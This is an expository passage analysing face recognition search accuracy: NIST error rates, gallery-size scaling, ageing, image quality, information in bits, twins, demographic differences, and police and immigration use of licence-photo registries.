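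Rankings also depend on the type of photograph. In one round, Paravision placed eighth with mugshots in the 12-million gallery but fourth with kiosk photographs. A buyer who mainly has blurred camera frames would learn more from the kiosk ranking.

### Why misses grow slowly with the size of the gallery

The miss rate rises much more slowly than the size of the gallery, even though a larger gallery contains more people who might outscore the right one. In 2018 the best program failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of searches of 640,000 people, and in 0.31% of searches of 12 million. The gallery was almost 19 times as large, but the miss rate rose by only a fifth.

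NIST found that the rank-one miss rate is approximately a × N^b, where N is the number of people in the gallery, a is a constant for each program, and b is about 0.06 for some of the more accurate ones. Doubling the gallery multiplies the miss rate by 2^0.06, or about 1.04. Enlarging it 18.75 times, from 640,000 to 12 million people, multiplies the rate by 18.75^0.06, or about 1.19, which accounts for the rise from 0.26% to 0.31%.

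In a face search, most people score far higher against their own photograph than any stranger on file does. Adding millions of people raises the best lookalike's score only slightly. This can push the right person out of first place only if their own score was already weak, usually because one of the photographs is poor or old.

When a face search uses a fixed threshold, the false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above it. Searching a database of N people for someone who isn't in it requires N such comparisons, so the chance that at least one scores too high is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. When this chance is small, it is about N × FMR, so a database with ten times as many people returns an innocent person in about ten times as many searches.

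The false match rate has to be extremely low before a search of millions is useful without human review. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone with Face ID at about one in a million. That is low enough for a phone, which makes one comparison, but a program with the same rate would return an average of 12 strangers from a gallery of 12 million. In the 2021 tests, Grother and colleagues calculated the false match rate needed for an FPIR of 0.25% at that gallery size. NIST's 331,201 absent-person searches involved almost four trillion comparisons. At an FPIR of 0.25%, 828 of those searches would return someone, or about one false match in five billion comparisons. If the gallery grew to 120 million with the same threshold, FPIR would rise to about 2.5%.

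An operator can keep FPIR constant as the gallery grows by raising the threshold, but this causes more misses. The increase varies between programs. In the 2023 results, with FPIR held at 0.3%, enlarging the gallery from 1.6 million to 12 million people raised the lowest miss rate only from 0.10% to 0.12%, but raised Neurotechnology's from 0.26% to 0.65%.

The number of comparisons also affects speed. In 2018 the more accurate programs took from under a millisecond to half a second to search a million people. Some were fast because they built an index that let them skip most of the gallery. The fastest, from the German company Dermalog, searched 12 million templates in 0.85 milliseconds, but it was much less accurate than a slower version from the same company.

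### Ageing

Time between photographs matters more than the size of the gallery. In 2018, NIST tested the effect of time by putting the earliest mugshots of 3.1 million adults in a gallery and searching it with 10.3 million later photographs, taken up to 18 years afterwards. The best program failed to rank the right person first in 0.3% of searches when the photographs were no more than two years apart, and in 0.4% after 14 to 18 years. For Idemia's program at the time, the rate rose from 1.1% to 5.1%.

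With a threshold allowing one false result in 1,000 searches, the increase was much larger. The best program went from 0.7% to 2.7%, Microsoft's from 2.7% to 25.9%, and one from Cogent from 5.8% to 42.1%. An older face usually still resembles its own early photograph more than anyone else's, so that photograph often stays in first place, but its score falls and a strict threshold rejects it.

These were all adults. Teenagers' faces change faster, which matters for licence registries because many people first apply at about 16. In a test with 1.6 million border photographs, Clearview AI's program of February 2024 missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who were young teenagers in their gallery photograph and ten years older in the probe. It did best with people aged 30 to 60 in the gallery photograph. A registry can limit these misses by taking a new photograph at each renewal. Keeping the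 old ones also helps, since NIST found that several photographs of each person could cut misses by as much as half.

### Side views and poor images

Programs work best on a face that looks straight at the camera. Grother put the limits for a good photograph at about eight degrees of sideways tilt and five degrees of turning or nodding. Leading programs can now handle much larger angles. In 2018 NIST reported that a few could already match full side views to frontal mugshots about as well as the best programs of 2010 had matched two frontal photographs. By 2023 the best program missed about 5% of people in side views, roughly 60 times the lowest miss rate among its rivals for frontal mugshots in a gallery of the same size.

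For his 2026 talk, Grother added his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and used ten programs to search for it with other pictures of himself. The portrait came first with a high score when he searched with a picture in shadow, one in full profile and one taken 17 years later. Some pictures still caused trouble. With one, the portrait fell outside the top 50, and with another, only one program found it, in 15th place. Because these are hand-picked photographs of one man, the results show what can happen but not how often.

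Poor image quality has a larger effect when a search uses a threshold. In 2018 NIST compared mugshots, pictures from cheap webcams and "wild" photographs, meaning press and amateur pictures taken without face recognition in mind. A Microsoft program failed to rank the right person first for 0.3% of mugshots, 1.1% of webcam pictures and 3.3% of wild photographs. With the threshold set to allow one false result in 100 searches, the program missed 1.2%, 4.1% and 34.4%. The wild figures somewhat overstate the misses to expect in a licence search, because the gallery photographs in that test were also wild.

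A bad picture can also produce false matches. Grother showed that an image of only 32 by 24 pixels could score highly against a photograph of someone else, and that false matches became more common as the head turned away from the camera. This is probably because a picture with little detail gives the network little information for telling people apart. A threshold chosen using good portraits may therefore be too low for a blurred frame, and a high score from such a frame is less reliable than the same score from a passport photograph.

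### From mugshots to street cameras

The camera above the shop counter records only the view of the robber it happens to get, whereas a police photographer can ask a prisoner to face the camera and can retake a bad picture. NIST's one-to-many tests don't include searches of crime-scene frames against licence photographs, so we have to estimate from tests that resemble this case in some respects.

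The kiosk test is probably the closest. Its probes come from cameras fixed above the touchscreens of immigration kiosks. People look down at the screen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, and the camera cuts off part of some faces. Ceiling lights leave some pictures too dark. The gallery consists of good portraits, like those in a licence registry. In 2021 even the more accurate programs often missed more than 20% of people. By 2023 the best program failed to rank the right person first in 3.87% of searches, about 40 times the best rate for border-crossing photographs with a gallery of the same size. When matches had to score above a threshold, Neurotechnology's otherwise strong program still missed 24.12%.

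The kiosk pictures are still in some ways easier to match than the shop frame, because the travellers were standing close to the camera and had no reason to hide their faces. But a shop camera records video, so the police can choose the best frame or submit several.

Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, tested 31 programs on footage of people mostly walking past cameras without looking at them. NIST had first used some of the footage in 2015, so the results show how much the best programs had improved by 2024. In a concourse filmed by ten professional cameras, with a gallery of 48,000 people, the lowest miss rate fell from 35% to 5%. In a public space with both professional and outdated cameras, and a gallery of 4,800, it fell from 26% to 1%. For television footage of celebrities, it fell from 62% but was still 20%, even though the gallery had only 935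 people. The faces in that footage were often turned far to one side, and the gallery pictures were uncontrolled too.

These results are encouraging for street cameras, but the galleries were small. A registry of 10 million people is more than 200 times the size of the largest gallery in the video test, so it would produce about 200 times as many false matches at the same threshold. The programs could also choose the clearest moments from a whole clip, which police cannot do if the shop kept only one still image.

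Hom and colleagues tested face recognition programs using long lenses and cooperative volunteers. The programs could recognise people at 300 metres, even through air distorted by heat, but their accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond.

A leading program would probably rank the shop robber's licence photograph first in well over nine searches out of ten, if he has a licence in that state, the photograph is fairly recent and the frame is no worse than a typical kiosk picture. An older or weaker program could do much worse.

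## How much identifying information a face carries

How much a face narrows the pool depends on how rarely a stranger would match it, not on the length of a candidate list. Published estimates of the information in a face run from 2.6 bits, enough to tell about six people apart, to 55 bits, enough for a population more than four million times the world's. The estimates differ mostly because researchers measured different things.

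### Bits from the false match rate

The simplest measure of the information in a face match uses the false match rate (FMR), the share of strangers who would match a given photograph. A match carries −log₂ FMR bits, just as a trait that fits a share p of the population carries −log₂ p bits. If one stranger in 1,024 would match the photograph, a match carries 10 bits.

NIST calculated such a rate for its 2018 mugshot tests from searches for 331,254 people who were not in the gallery of 12 million people. Many people in the gallery had several photographs, for a total of 26.1 million, so the searches took about 8.6 trillion comparisons. At a threshold where one in 400 of these searches returns someone, 828 searches produce a false positive. That is about one per 10 billion comparisons, or 33 bits.

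NIST's 2021 figure of one in five billion comes from the same calculation with each person counted once, and gives 32 bits. This per-person figure is more useful to the police, because an innocent person with several photographs on file has several chances to match. Both figures assume that the program compares the probe with every template in the gallery, but some programs skip most of them.

In a registry of 10 million people with one photograph each, a match worth 33 bits would fit an average of only 0.001 strangers. But a threshold this strict also causes misses. Tightening it further, from one false result in 400 searches to one in 1,000, adds only 1.3 bits. At the stricter setting, the best program missed 7.9% of the people who were in this gallery, and all but two of the leading programs missed more than 10%.

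Newer programs miss far fewer people. The best program in the 2023 results that Neurotechnology published missed 0.12% at a threshold equivalent to about 32 bits.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results at several thresholds. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec program that British police were then using to search the Police National Database. The probes were sharp photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photographs. Dividing the share of searches that returned a stranger by the size of the gallery gives an approximate false match rate, and from that the bits:

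| Threshold | Searches that found a person in the gallery | Searches for an absent person that returned someone | Bits carried by a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 18.8 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 20.3 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 22.7 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 26.4 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | over 26 |

(The first two rows include a correction, because at those thresholds one search can easily return several strangers.)

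The same photographs can also give different amounts of information in different programs. The match between Patrick Grother's two pictures of John Lennon gave 9 bits on the 2014 program and at least 21 on the 2025 one. A number of bits for "a face" therefore means little without the program, the threshold and the kind of photograph.

### Bits from the spread of scores

A false match rate treats all scores above the threshold alike, although a very high score is stronger evidence than one that barely passes. In 2006, Andy Adler and two colleagues proposed a measure that does not use a threshold. It expresses how much a measurement reduces uncertainty about who somebody is, as Candel (2023) explains in *The Theoretical Limits of Biometry*.

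The calculation compares two distributions, one for pairs of photographs of the same person and one for pairs of different people. Let p(s) be the share of same-person pairs with score s, and q(s) the share of different-person pairs with that score. The information is the average of log₂ [p(s)/q(s)] over the same-person pairs:

D = Σ p(s) × log₂ [p(s)/q(s)]

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An invented example with three bands of scores shows how it works:

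| Score | Same person | Different people | log₂ of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.01% | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| Middle | 9% | 0.99% | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Low | 1% | 99% | −6.6 | −0.1 |

The divergence totals 12 bits. If the program accepted only high scores, each match would carry 13.3 bits, but the program would miss 10% of people. The divergence is lower because it includes those people.

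*How Unique Is a Face* (Balazia, Happy and colleagues, 2021) lists estimates of the identifying information in a face that range from 2.6 bits, in a 2003 comparison of passwords and biometrics, to 55 bits, in Adler's work. Candel quotes 46.9 bits for Adler's approach and 12.62 bits from another study of faces. She could not tell whether the methods, the programs or the photographs caused the differences. Estimates for the iris range from 10 to 249 bits, which suggests that the method matters a great deal.

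Adler's approach measures the individual features in a template. Balazia and colleagues point out that researchers can inflate this kind of estimate by including more features. Other researchers used only the final similarity scores, which avoids that problem but loses any information the scores don't capture.

Small databases also make p much harder to estimate than q. Ten photographs each of 100 people, for example, give 495,000 pairs of different people but only 4,500 pairs of the same person. The rarest scores in q are hard to estimate too. A value of 46.9 bits corresponds to odds of one in 130 trillion, and no face database of that period contained anything like that many pairs, so the figure must depend on a curve that the researchers fitted to much more common scores.

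Balazia and colleagues' own results are lower than any of these. They ran six neural networks on four sets of photographs, using a formula that in effect compares average distances between templates. With the best network, photographs of different people in a laboratory set of 40 people were about twice as far apart as photographs of the same person, which amounts to 1 bit. In a set of 10,347 people from a film website, they were only 18% further apart, or 0.24 bits. Five of the six networks had been trained to recognise objects in general, not faces, so these values are weak evidence of what a police program can do.

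In that experiment, a face carried less identifying information when the set contained only men, only women or only people within the same ten-year age range, because such people look more alike. Part of the information in a face match is therefore the person's sex and approximate age. An investigator who adds the bits for "male, about forty" to the bits for a face match counts some information twice.

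### How many faces a program can keep apart

Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2017), in *On the Capacity of Face Representation*, also estimated a program's capacity, the number of people its templates can represent without confusing them. They treated this as a packing problem. A template of 128 numbers is a point in a space with 128 dimensions. Photographs of one person form a small cloud of points, and photographs of everybody form a large one. Dividing the volume of the large cloud by that of a small one gives an upper limit on how many people can fit. A stricter limit on the false match rate makes each person's cloud larger, so fewer people fit.

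They applied the method to two neural networks, FaceNet and SphereFace, using a difficult set of photographs and video frames. At a false match rate of 1%, the limit was 27,000 people for FaceNet and 84,000 for SphereFace. At 0.1%, the limits fell to 2,200 and 3,600. At 0.001%, the paper gives FaceNet's limit as 16, 63 and 70 in different places.

Even these limits were optimistic. At a false match rate of 0.1%, FaceNet should in theory have recognised 2,200 people without a miss, but in a test with 3,531 people it accepted only 43% of same-person pairs. Daugman (2023), in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, argues that dividing volumes gives an extreme upper limit, because the clouds of two similar people can overlap.

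The result also depends heavily on whose photographs are used to set the size of a small cloud. For FaceNet at a false match rate of 1%, the capacity was 160 trillion (47 bits) using the person whose photographs varied least, 500 million (29 bits) using the median person, and 27,000 (15 bits) using the person whose photographs varied most. Gong and colleagues used the lowest figure, arguing that photographs vary widely in real use. Their choice seems sensible for street cameras, but it makes the estimate almost ten orders of magnitude lower than the highest figure.

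Razeghi (2026), in *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification*, counted distinguishable computer-generated people instead of estimating volumes, using up to 24 pictures of each person. Razeghi used 50 of these people to set each face recognition program's threshold at a false match rate of one in 1,000. Razeghi then looked among another 200 for the largest group in which each person's pictures matched one another at least 95% of the time and the program told any two people apart at least 95% of the time.

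The best of three programs could tell 58 of the 200 people apart, and the others nine and two. With the best program, 130 people failed because their own pictures did not match one another reliably enough, and confusion with others ruled out only 12 more. When Razeghi repeated the experiment with different divisions of the same 250 people, the best program's total ranged from 44 to 61. The faces were artificial and the sample was small, so these totals do not apply to a licence registry.

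Razeghi set the matching thresholds on a standard collection of real photographs, where one in 1,000 pairs of different people matched, so a match carried 10 bits of information. With the same thresholds, 2.6% to 9.1% of pairs of different artificial people matched, so a match carried only 3.5 to 5.3 bits. This matters in practice because a threshold set on good portraits could also produce more false matches on frames from a shop camera.

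### Telling everyone apart

Searching for the shop robber in a registry of N people takes N comparisons. A licensing office that wants to know whether anybody holds two licences has to compare everyone with everyone else, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons.

Daugman, a Cambridge computer scientist who developed the best-known method of iris recognition, calls this the biometric birthday problem. In the original puzzle, two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs. For faces, the question is how many people a database can hold before a false match between some pair is more likely than not.

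The chance that no pair matches falsely is (1 − FMR)^(N(N−1)/2). It drops below one half when

N(N − 1)/2 × ln(1 − FMR) < ln 0.5 = −0.693.

For a small false match rate, ln(1 − FMR) is almost exactly −FMR, and for a large group N(N − 1) is close to N². The condition then becomes N² × FMR > 1.386, or

N > √(1.386/FMR).

At a false match rate of one in 1,000, the answer is 38 people. They form 703 pairs, and 0.999^703 is 0.495. Daugman suggests looking at the first 38 people behind you in a passport queue and trying to spot the pair. His figures for lower rates are:

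| False match rate | Bits | People needed before a false match is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 38 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 1,177 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 37,229 |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 50 | 37 million |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 60 | 1.2 billion |

By the formula, telling N people apart with an even chance of no false match takes 2 log₂ N − 0.47 bits, about twice the log₂ N bits needed to find one person. For a registry of 10 million, that is 46 bits rather than 23.3. By Candel's version of the formula, reducing the chance of a false match to 1% takes another six bits.

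### Ten bits or 33

Daugman thinks that faces alone cannot reliably identify people in a population as large as a country's. The eyes, nose and mouth have to function, which limits how much they can vary, and the two sides of a face are roughly the same. He takes a false match rate of one in 1,000, or 10 bits, as a good benchmark for face recognition. India compared all 1.4 billion of its citizens with one another to prevent people from enrolling twice in its national identity programme, and Daugman argues that a system using only faces would have produced an overwhelming number of false matches.

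NIST's rate of one in 10 billion is ten million times lower than Daugman's benchmark of one in 1,000. The main reason is probably that an operator can choose a stricter setting than one in 1,000. Image quality also matters, since Daugman's benchmark covers a wide range of photographs and NIST's figure applies to mugshots. Daugman also relies partly on an older test, from 2016.

Whether the false matches are manageable then depends on the number of comparisons. A registry of 10 million people contains 50 trillion pairs. A search for duplicates would produce 50 billion false matches at Daugman's rate, making it useless, but about 4,800 at NIST's rate, which a licensing office could check by hand. India's population forms almost 10¹⁸ pairs, so even NIST's rate would produce about 94 million false matches. Daugman therefore seems right about India but too pessimistic about an American state.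 The search for the shop robber is far easier than either, since it takes only 10 million comparisons.

Irises do have an advantage, but it is smaller than you would expect from their 245 bits. That figure measures how much iris templates vary, but a match has to allow for differences between two pictures of the same eye. When Daugman's method allowed 31% of a template's bits to disagree, NIST measured a false match rate of one in 165 million, or 27 bits. When the method allowed 28%, the rate was one in 40 billion, or 35 bits, which is close to the figure for a good mugshot.

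Daugman reports that an iris-recognition operator can gain another 13 to 17 bits while less than doubling the misses, and that a person's second eye is almost independent of the first. By contrast, strict face thresholds caused many more misses in NIST's 2018 tests.

### Twins, relatives and lookalikes

An average false match rate can hide the few people most likely to cause a mistake. NIST added a photograph of one twin to a gallery of 640,000 mugshots and searched for both twins. The other twin usually scored slightly lower than the one in the photograph, but often still passed a threshold that should produce a match in only one of every 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery. The face recognition programs rejected some fraternal twins, mostly in brother-and-sister pairs. All the programs NIST tested behaved in much the same way.

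The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included one pair of identical twins. Neither program it tested ever mistook one for the other, but comparing one twin with the other gave scores as high as normal scores for the same person. The laboratory left these comparisons out of its false positive rates. In searches for either twin, the gallery held photographs of both, so the program only had to rank the right one higher. The police have a harder problem if the robber has no licence but his twin does.

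Suppose police search for a robber in a registry of 10 million people that includes him and his identical twin. If a face match carries 33 bits of identifying information against unrelated people but almost none against the twin, it will fit the robber, his twin and an average of 0.001 other people. The search cuts the pool from 10 million to two, but more information of the same kind will not separate the twins. Including the twin in the registry hardly changes the average false match rate, because he is one person in 10 million.

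Balazia and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their divergence. It would be only about 1% lower in a set of 100 people made up of twin pairs than in a set without twins. So they devised a version that compares each person only with the most similar other person in the set. This version was almost zero for 435 people photographed at a festival for twins.

A large database contains many twins. Twins make up about 3% of recent American births, and Daugman estimates that about 1% of people have an identical twin. NIST estimated that hundreds of thousands of the 12 million people in its mugshot database were twins. Some of its searches were for people who were supposed to be absent from the gallery. Some of these people probably had a twin in the gallery, and a few were in it themselves under another name. Siblings and unrelated lookalikes also produce high scores.

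If twins and filing errors caused many of the 828 false positives, a match provides more than NIST's 33 bits for distinguishing the matched person from an ordinary stranger, and far fewer for distinguishing them from a close relative. For the police, a brother who lives near the shop may be a more serious alternative suspect than all the strangers in the state combined.

### Differences between groups

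False match rates also vary with ethnic origin, sex and age. A match carries 3.3 fewer bits for a group whose rate is ten times higher, and 6.6 fewer for one whose rate is 100 times higher. If a match carries 33 bits for one group, a search of a registry of 10 million people from that group will match an average of 0.001 strangers. For a group whose rate is 100 times higher, a search of a registry of the same size will match an average of 0.1 strangers.

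In its 2019 demographic study, NIST tested nearly 200 programs from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs of more than eight million people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of ten to more than 100, while miss rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. With good-quality application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Some programs from Chinese developers reversed this pattern, which suggests that the differences come partly from how developers build and train their programs.

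NIST also ran searches of 1.6 million American mugshots. Price (2019) reports in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that African American women had higher false positive rates in these searches. Not every program showed the difference, and those with the smallest differences were also among the most accurate. A police force can therefore reduce the problem by choosing one of those programs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page compares error rates by age, sex and race for individual one-to-one programs, in a table last updated in March 2025.

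The National Physical Laboratory's October 2025 tests allow a closer comparison of two programs, because it used the same volunteers and almost the same gallery for both. Besides the Cognitec program, it tested one from Idemia that the Home Office plans to use in a new national service. The gallery had about 30,000 photographs from each of six groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. The table shows how often searches for absent people returned someone, at thresholds that gave the two programs similar overall rates:

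| Person in the probe | Cognitec, 2.7% overall | Idemia, 2.0% overall |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| White women | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 1.9% |

With the Cognitec program, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women, a difference of nearly seven bits. The exact ratio is very uncertain because the figure for white women probably comes from a single false positive. But the difference between Black women (9.9%) and Black men (0.4%) is also large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The rate was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

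A stricter threshold reduced false positives for every group but increased the ratio between the groups' rates. At a threshold of 0.70, the Cognitec program returned someone in 51% of searches for Black people who were not in the database and 11.6% of searches for white people who were not in it, about four times as often. At 0.80, the rates were 5.5% and 0.04%, a ratio of more than 100.

An innocent person's risk also depends on how often the police search for people who look like them. The laboratory recalculated the Cognitec results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the probes had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of those arrested but 9% of the strangers ranked first, while white men made up 69% and 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the probes can matter more than bias in the program. That is a fair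 point about the total number of mistakes, but it does not make a match to a Black woman any more reliable.

The Idemia program did much better, ranking the right person first in all 3,513 searches in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a stranger was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group. At the looser threshold in the table, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups.

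These results come from sharp photographs, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and from a gallery much smaller than a licence registry. Even with no false positives in 3,914 searches, the true false positive rate could be nearly 0.1%. A registry of 10 million is about 55 times the size of the test gallery, so at the same threshold the program could return an innocent person in up to about 4% of searches for someone not in the registry.

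## Licence-photo registries and other large face databases

Many American licensing offices bought face recognition programs in the 2000s to catch drivers with suspended licences who applied for new ones under another name. The programs compared each new photograph with those already on file. They could also be used to look for the man from the shop camera among millions of licence holders, and police and federal agents began to ask for searches.

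### From duplicate checks to police searches

*Eighteen Years of Nightly Lineups*, from the newsletter footnote4a, traces this change in Iowa through contracts and public records. In 2006 the state's Department of Transportation signed a $1.4 million contract for a face recognition program. Each night since about 2007, the program has compared every new licence photograph with the whole database. An investigator who opens a case on two similar faces gathers driving records, a criminal history and a report from a commercial data broker.

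Iowa recorded 192 of these cases between January 2022 and November 2025. Of the 172 with an outcome, 110 ended in administrative action, usually a cancelled licence, and 20 in the merging of two records. Another 14 led to criminal charges, and 28 led to no action. The main purpose of scanning every applicant was to stop duplicate licences, and 72% of the closed cases ended in a charge or in administrative action beyond merging records, although the newsletter considers 14 charges a poor result for so much scanning. The program's error rate is unknown because the department has never tested it.

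In 2014 Iowa's Department of Public Safety paid to upgrade the program in exchange for access. The Department of Transportation also agreed that year to run searches for the FBI. Under a 2018 version of the agreement, the FBI sends a probe photo, and Iowa searches its photographs and returns a set of candidates with their identities. Iowa will process up to 15 probes a day.

### Who runs the search and who approves it

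To search Iowa's photographs, FBI agents send the probe to a unit called FACE Services. In *Face Recognition Technology*, Goodwin (2019) described the unit's work to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency. A specialist in the unit searches the FBI's mugshots and can also search, or request searches of, databases belonging to the State and Defense departments and 21 states. The specialist reviews the candidates and gives the agent at most two photographs, or none if nobody is a likely match.

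From August 2011 to April 2019, the unit received 153,636 probes and made 390,186 searches, about 2.5 for each probe. The GAO had asked the FBI to check whether the state programs were accurate enough for this work, but the FBI had not done so by 2019. Garvie and colleagues found that agents did not need reasonable suspicion, only an "allegation or information" pointing to a possible crime.

In Florida, officers ran the searches themselves. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office launched its face recognition system in 2001, and by 2016 the system held 22 million licence and identity-card photographs and 11 million photographs from law enforcement. Officers from 242 agencies made about 8,000 searches a month. They did not need reasonable suspicion to run a search, and the manual encouraged them to use the system "whenever practical". When Garvie and colleagues asked the sheriff whether his office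 audited searches for misuse, he answered, "No, not really." By 2019 the number of agencies had grown to 273, according to EFF's *Database Guide*.

Utah had more controls from the start. The Utah Statewide Information & Analysis Center's *Facial Recognition System* (2011), a two-page policy, required a case number and evidence of an active investigation. A supervisor had to approve the results before they left the centre, and the requesting officer was responsible for confirming the person's identity. After legislators objected to the searches in 2019, the state began returning a single result instead of several possible matches, FOX 13 reported. This exposes fewer innocent people to investigators, but it omits the right person whenever they aren't ranked first.

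Utah then put its rules into law. Under *Governmental Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), only the Department of Public Safety may run face searches on licence photographs. Police may request a search only to investigate a felony, a violent crime or a threat to life, or to identify someone who is dead, incapacitated or at risk. When investigating a crime, they must explain in writing why there is a "fair probability" that the person in the probe image is connected to it. A trained employee compares the faces by eye and asks a second person to check any probable match. If the two disagree, the department tells the police the search found nothing. Police must tell the prosecutor that they used face recognition, and the licensing office must tell applicants that it may use their photographs this way.

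"Fair probability" is the usual American test for a search warrant, but in Utah a state employee, rather than a judge, applies it to face searches. The shop frame would pass easily because it shows the man emptying the till. A photograph of a peaceful demonstrator would probably fail. The test therefore protects the person in the probe but does little for the people in the gallery, because the program compares all of them with every probe that passes.

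### Counting images and counting people

Published sizes of face databases usually count photographs. Licensing offices keep old pictures after a renewal, so the number of people is much lower:

| Collection | Images | People | Images per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa licences, 2013 | 12 million | 2.1 million | 5.7 |
| Florida licences and identity cards, 2016 | 22 million | 7 million | 3.1 |
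| Photographs from 16 states open to the FBI, 2016 | 235 million | 64 million | 3.7 |

(The last two rows are approximate. They count people as drivers, but some of the photographs come from identity cards, and four of the 16 states also included mugshots.)

The best-known total is the 641 million photographs that FACE Services could search in April 2019. Consumer Reports described them as licence and identity photographs from 21 states, but the total also includes photographs of visa applicants and people in police files. EFF noted that the total had grown by 230 million in three years. Goodwin testified that it counts photographs, not identities. If each person had four photographs, the total would represent about 160 million people, some of them foreign visa applicants.

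In 2016, a Georgetown University study by Garvie and colleagues estimated that police could search photographs of more than 117 million American adults, or 48%, mostly because at least 26 states allowed searches of licence photographs. *ICE leverages people's trust in state DMVs to target deportations*, part of Georgetown's 2022 study American Dragnet, covers only Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. ICE had requested face searches in at least 14 states since 2015 and had a contract for access in another. Together these states had at least 83 million drivers, about one in three American adults. This lower figure does not mean that coverage fell, because it covers only one agency. When Georgetown reissued the study in 2025, its *Foreword* repeated the estimate and said there were no updated findings.

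The share of adults on file is also different from coverage in a particular case, which is the probability that the person sought is in the database. Rudolph (2019), in *Statement of Harrison Rudolph*, told Utah legislators that the state had routinely searched more than five million licence and identity photographs, affecting nearly every adult there. Yet most searches found nobody. The Utah Department of Public Safety's *Facial Recognition Program* gives the results since December 2015:

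| Who asked | Searches | Reported matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local police | 263 | 50 | 19.0% |
| Federal agencies | 3,284 | 184 | 5.6% |
| Police from other states | 357 | 15 | 4.2% |

The department explains the difference by saying that people sought by federal agencies are less likely to have applied for a Utah licence. If the federal and local probe photos were equally good, a federal target was less than a third as likely as a local one to be on file. Poor pictures and cautious reviewers probably explain more of the low local rate than missing licences do, though the department's figures are not enough to separate these causes.

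### Immigration and web photographs

Many people without an American licence are in immigration databases. Since 2025 ICE agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people they stop. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) reported that the app draws on more than 1.2 billion face images held by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union says the department's main biometric database covers more than 270 million people. If both figures describe roughly the same collection, it holds between four and five images per person.

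A single face scan may not search all of them. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the app first sends the photograph to a service the border agency runs for checking travellers. If that finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints and use them to search the main biometric database. Footnote4a cites reports that the app compares faces with about 200 million images, a figure that may refer to a smaller gallery for the face search. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* notes that ICE relies on the same matching systems used at border crossings and airports.

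People cannot refuse a scan by ICE's app, according to a DHS document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. The department keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens and of people for whom the app found no match. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, notes that the app can reportedly also search Nlets, a network police use to exchange licence records. That would let an agent look up a licence record once the app has supplied a name, which is different from comparing a face with every licence photograph.

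The app is also spreading beyond ICE. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a DHS document with plans to issue the technology to local police.

Clearview AI built a larger collection by copying photographs from websites and social media, and has advertised more than 50 billion images. That is about six for every person alive, but the company cannot know how many different people they show. A licence registry covers the adults of one state fairly evenly, whereas Clearview's collection can include foreign visitors and people who have never held a licence, but may miss people who keep their pictures off the web. It also gives police less to work with, because its photographs come with links to web pages instead of the verified names attached to licence photographs. A linked page may name the person, someone else in the picture or nobody.

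### From arrested people to nearly all adults

Suppose the police search the shop frame against 500,000 mugshots, about the low end of what San Francisco police could search in 2016, and then against 10 million licence photographs. Each person has one photograph on file. The false match rate is one in 10 million in both searches, and the program finds the robber 90% of the time if he is there. The coverage figures are guesses:

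| | 500,000 mugshots | 10 million licences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the robber is on file | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that the search returns him | 27% | 72% |
| Strangers expected in the results | 0.05 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one stranger | 5% | 63% |

The licence search is far more likely to find him, but its chance of returning him and nobody else is 26% (0.72 × 0.37), the same as for the mugshot search (0.27 × 0.95). At this threshold, the larger gallery's extra chance of finding him comes almost entirely from results that also include an innocent person.

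The larger gallery becomes clearly better at a stricter threshold, if the frame is sharp enough to use one. Suppose the police set the false match rate at one in a billion, and the program then finds the robber 80% of the time if he is on file. The chance that it returns only him is 24% with the mugshots and 63% with the licences.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference between the galleries. Most people with mugshots are men, so a man's face has more potential lookalikes per thousand mugshots than per thousand licence photographs. If three-quarters of the mugshots and half of the licence photographs show men, and only men resemble the robber, the licence search would return about 13 times as many strangers as the mugshot search, rather than 20 times as many.

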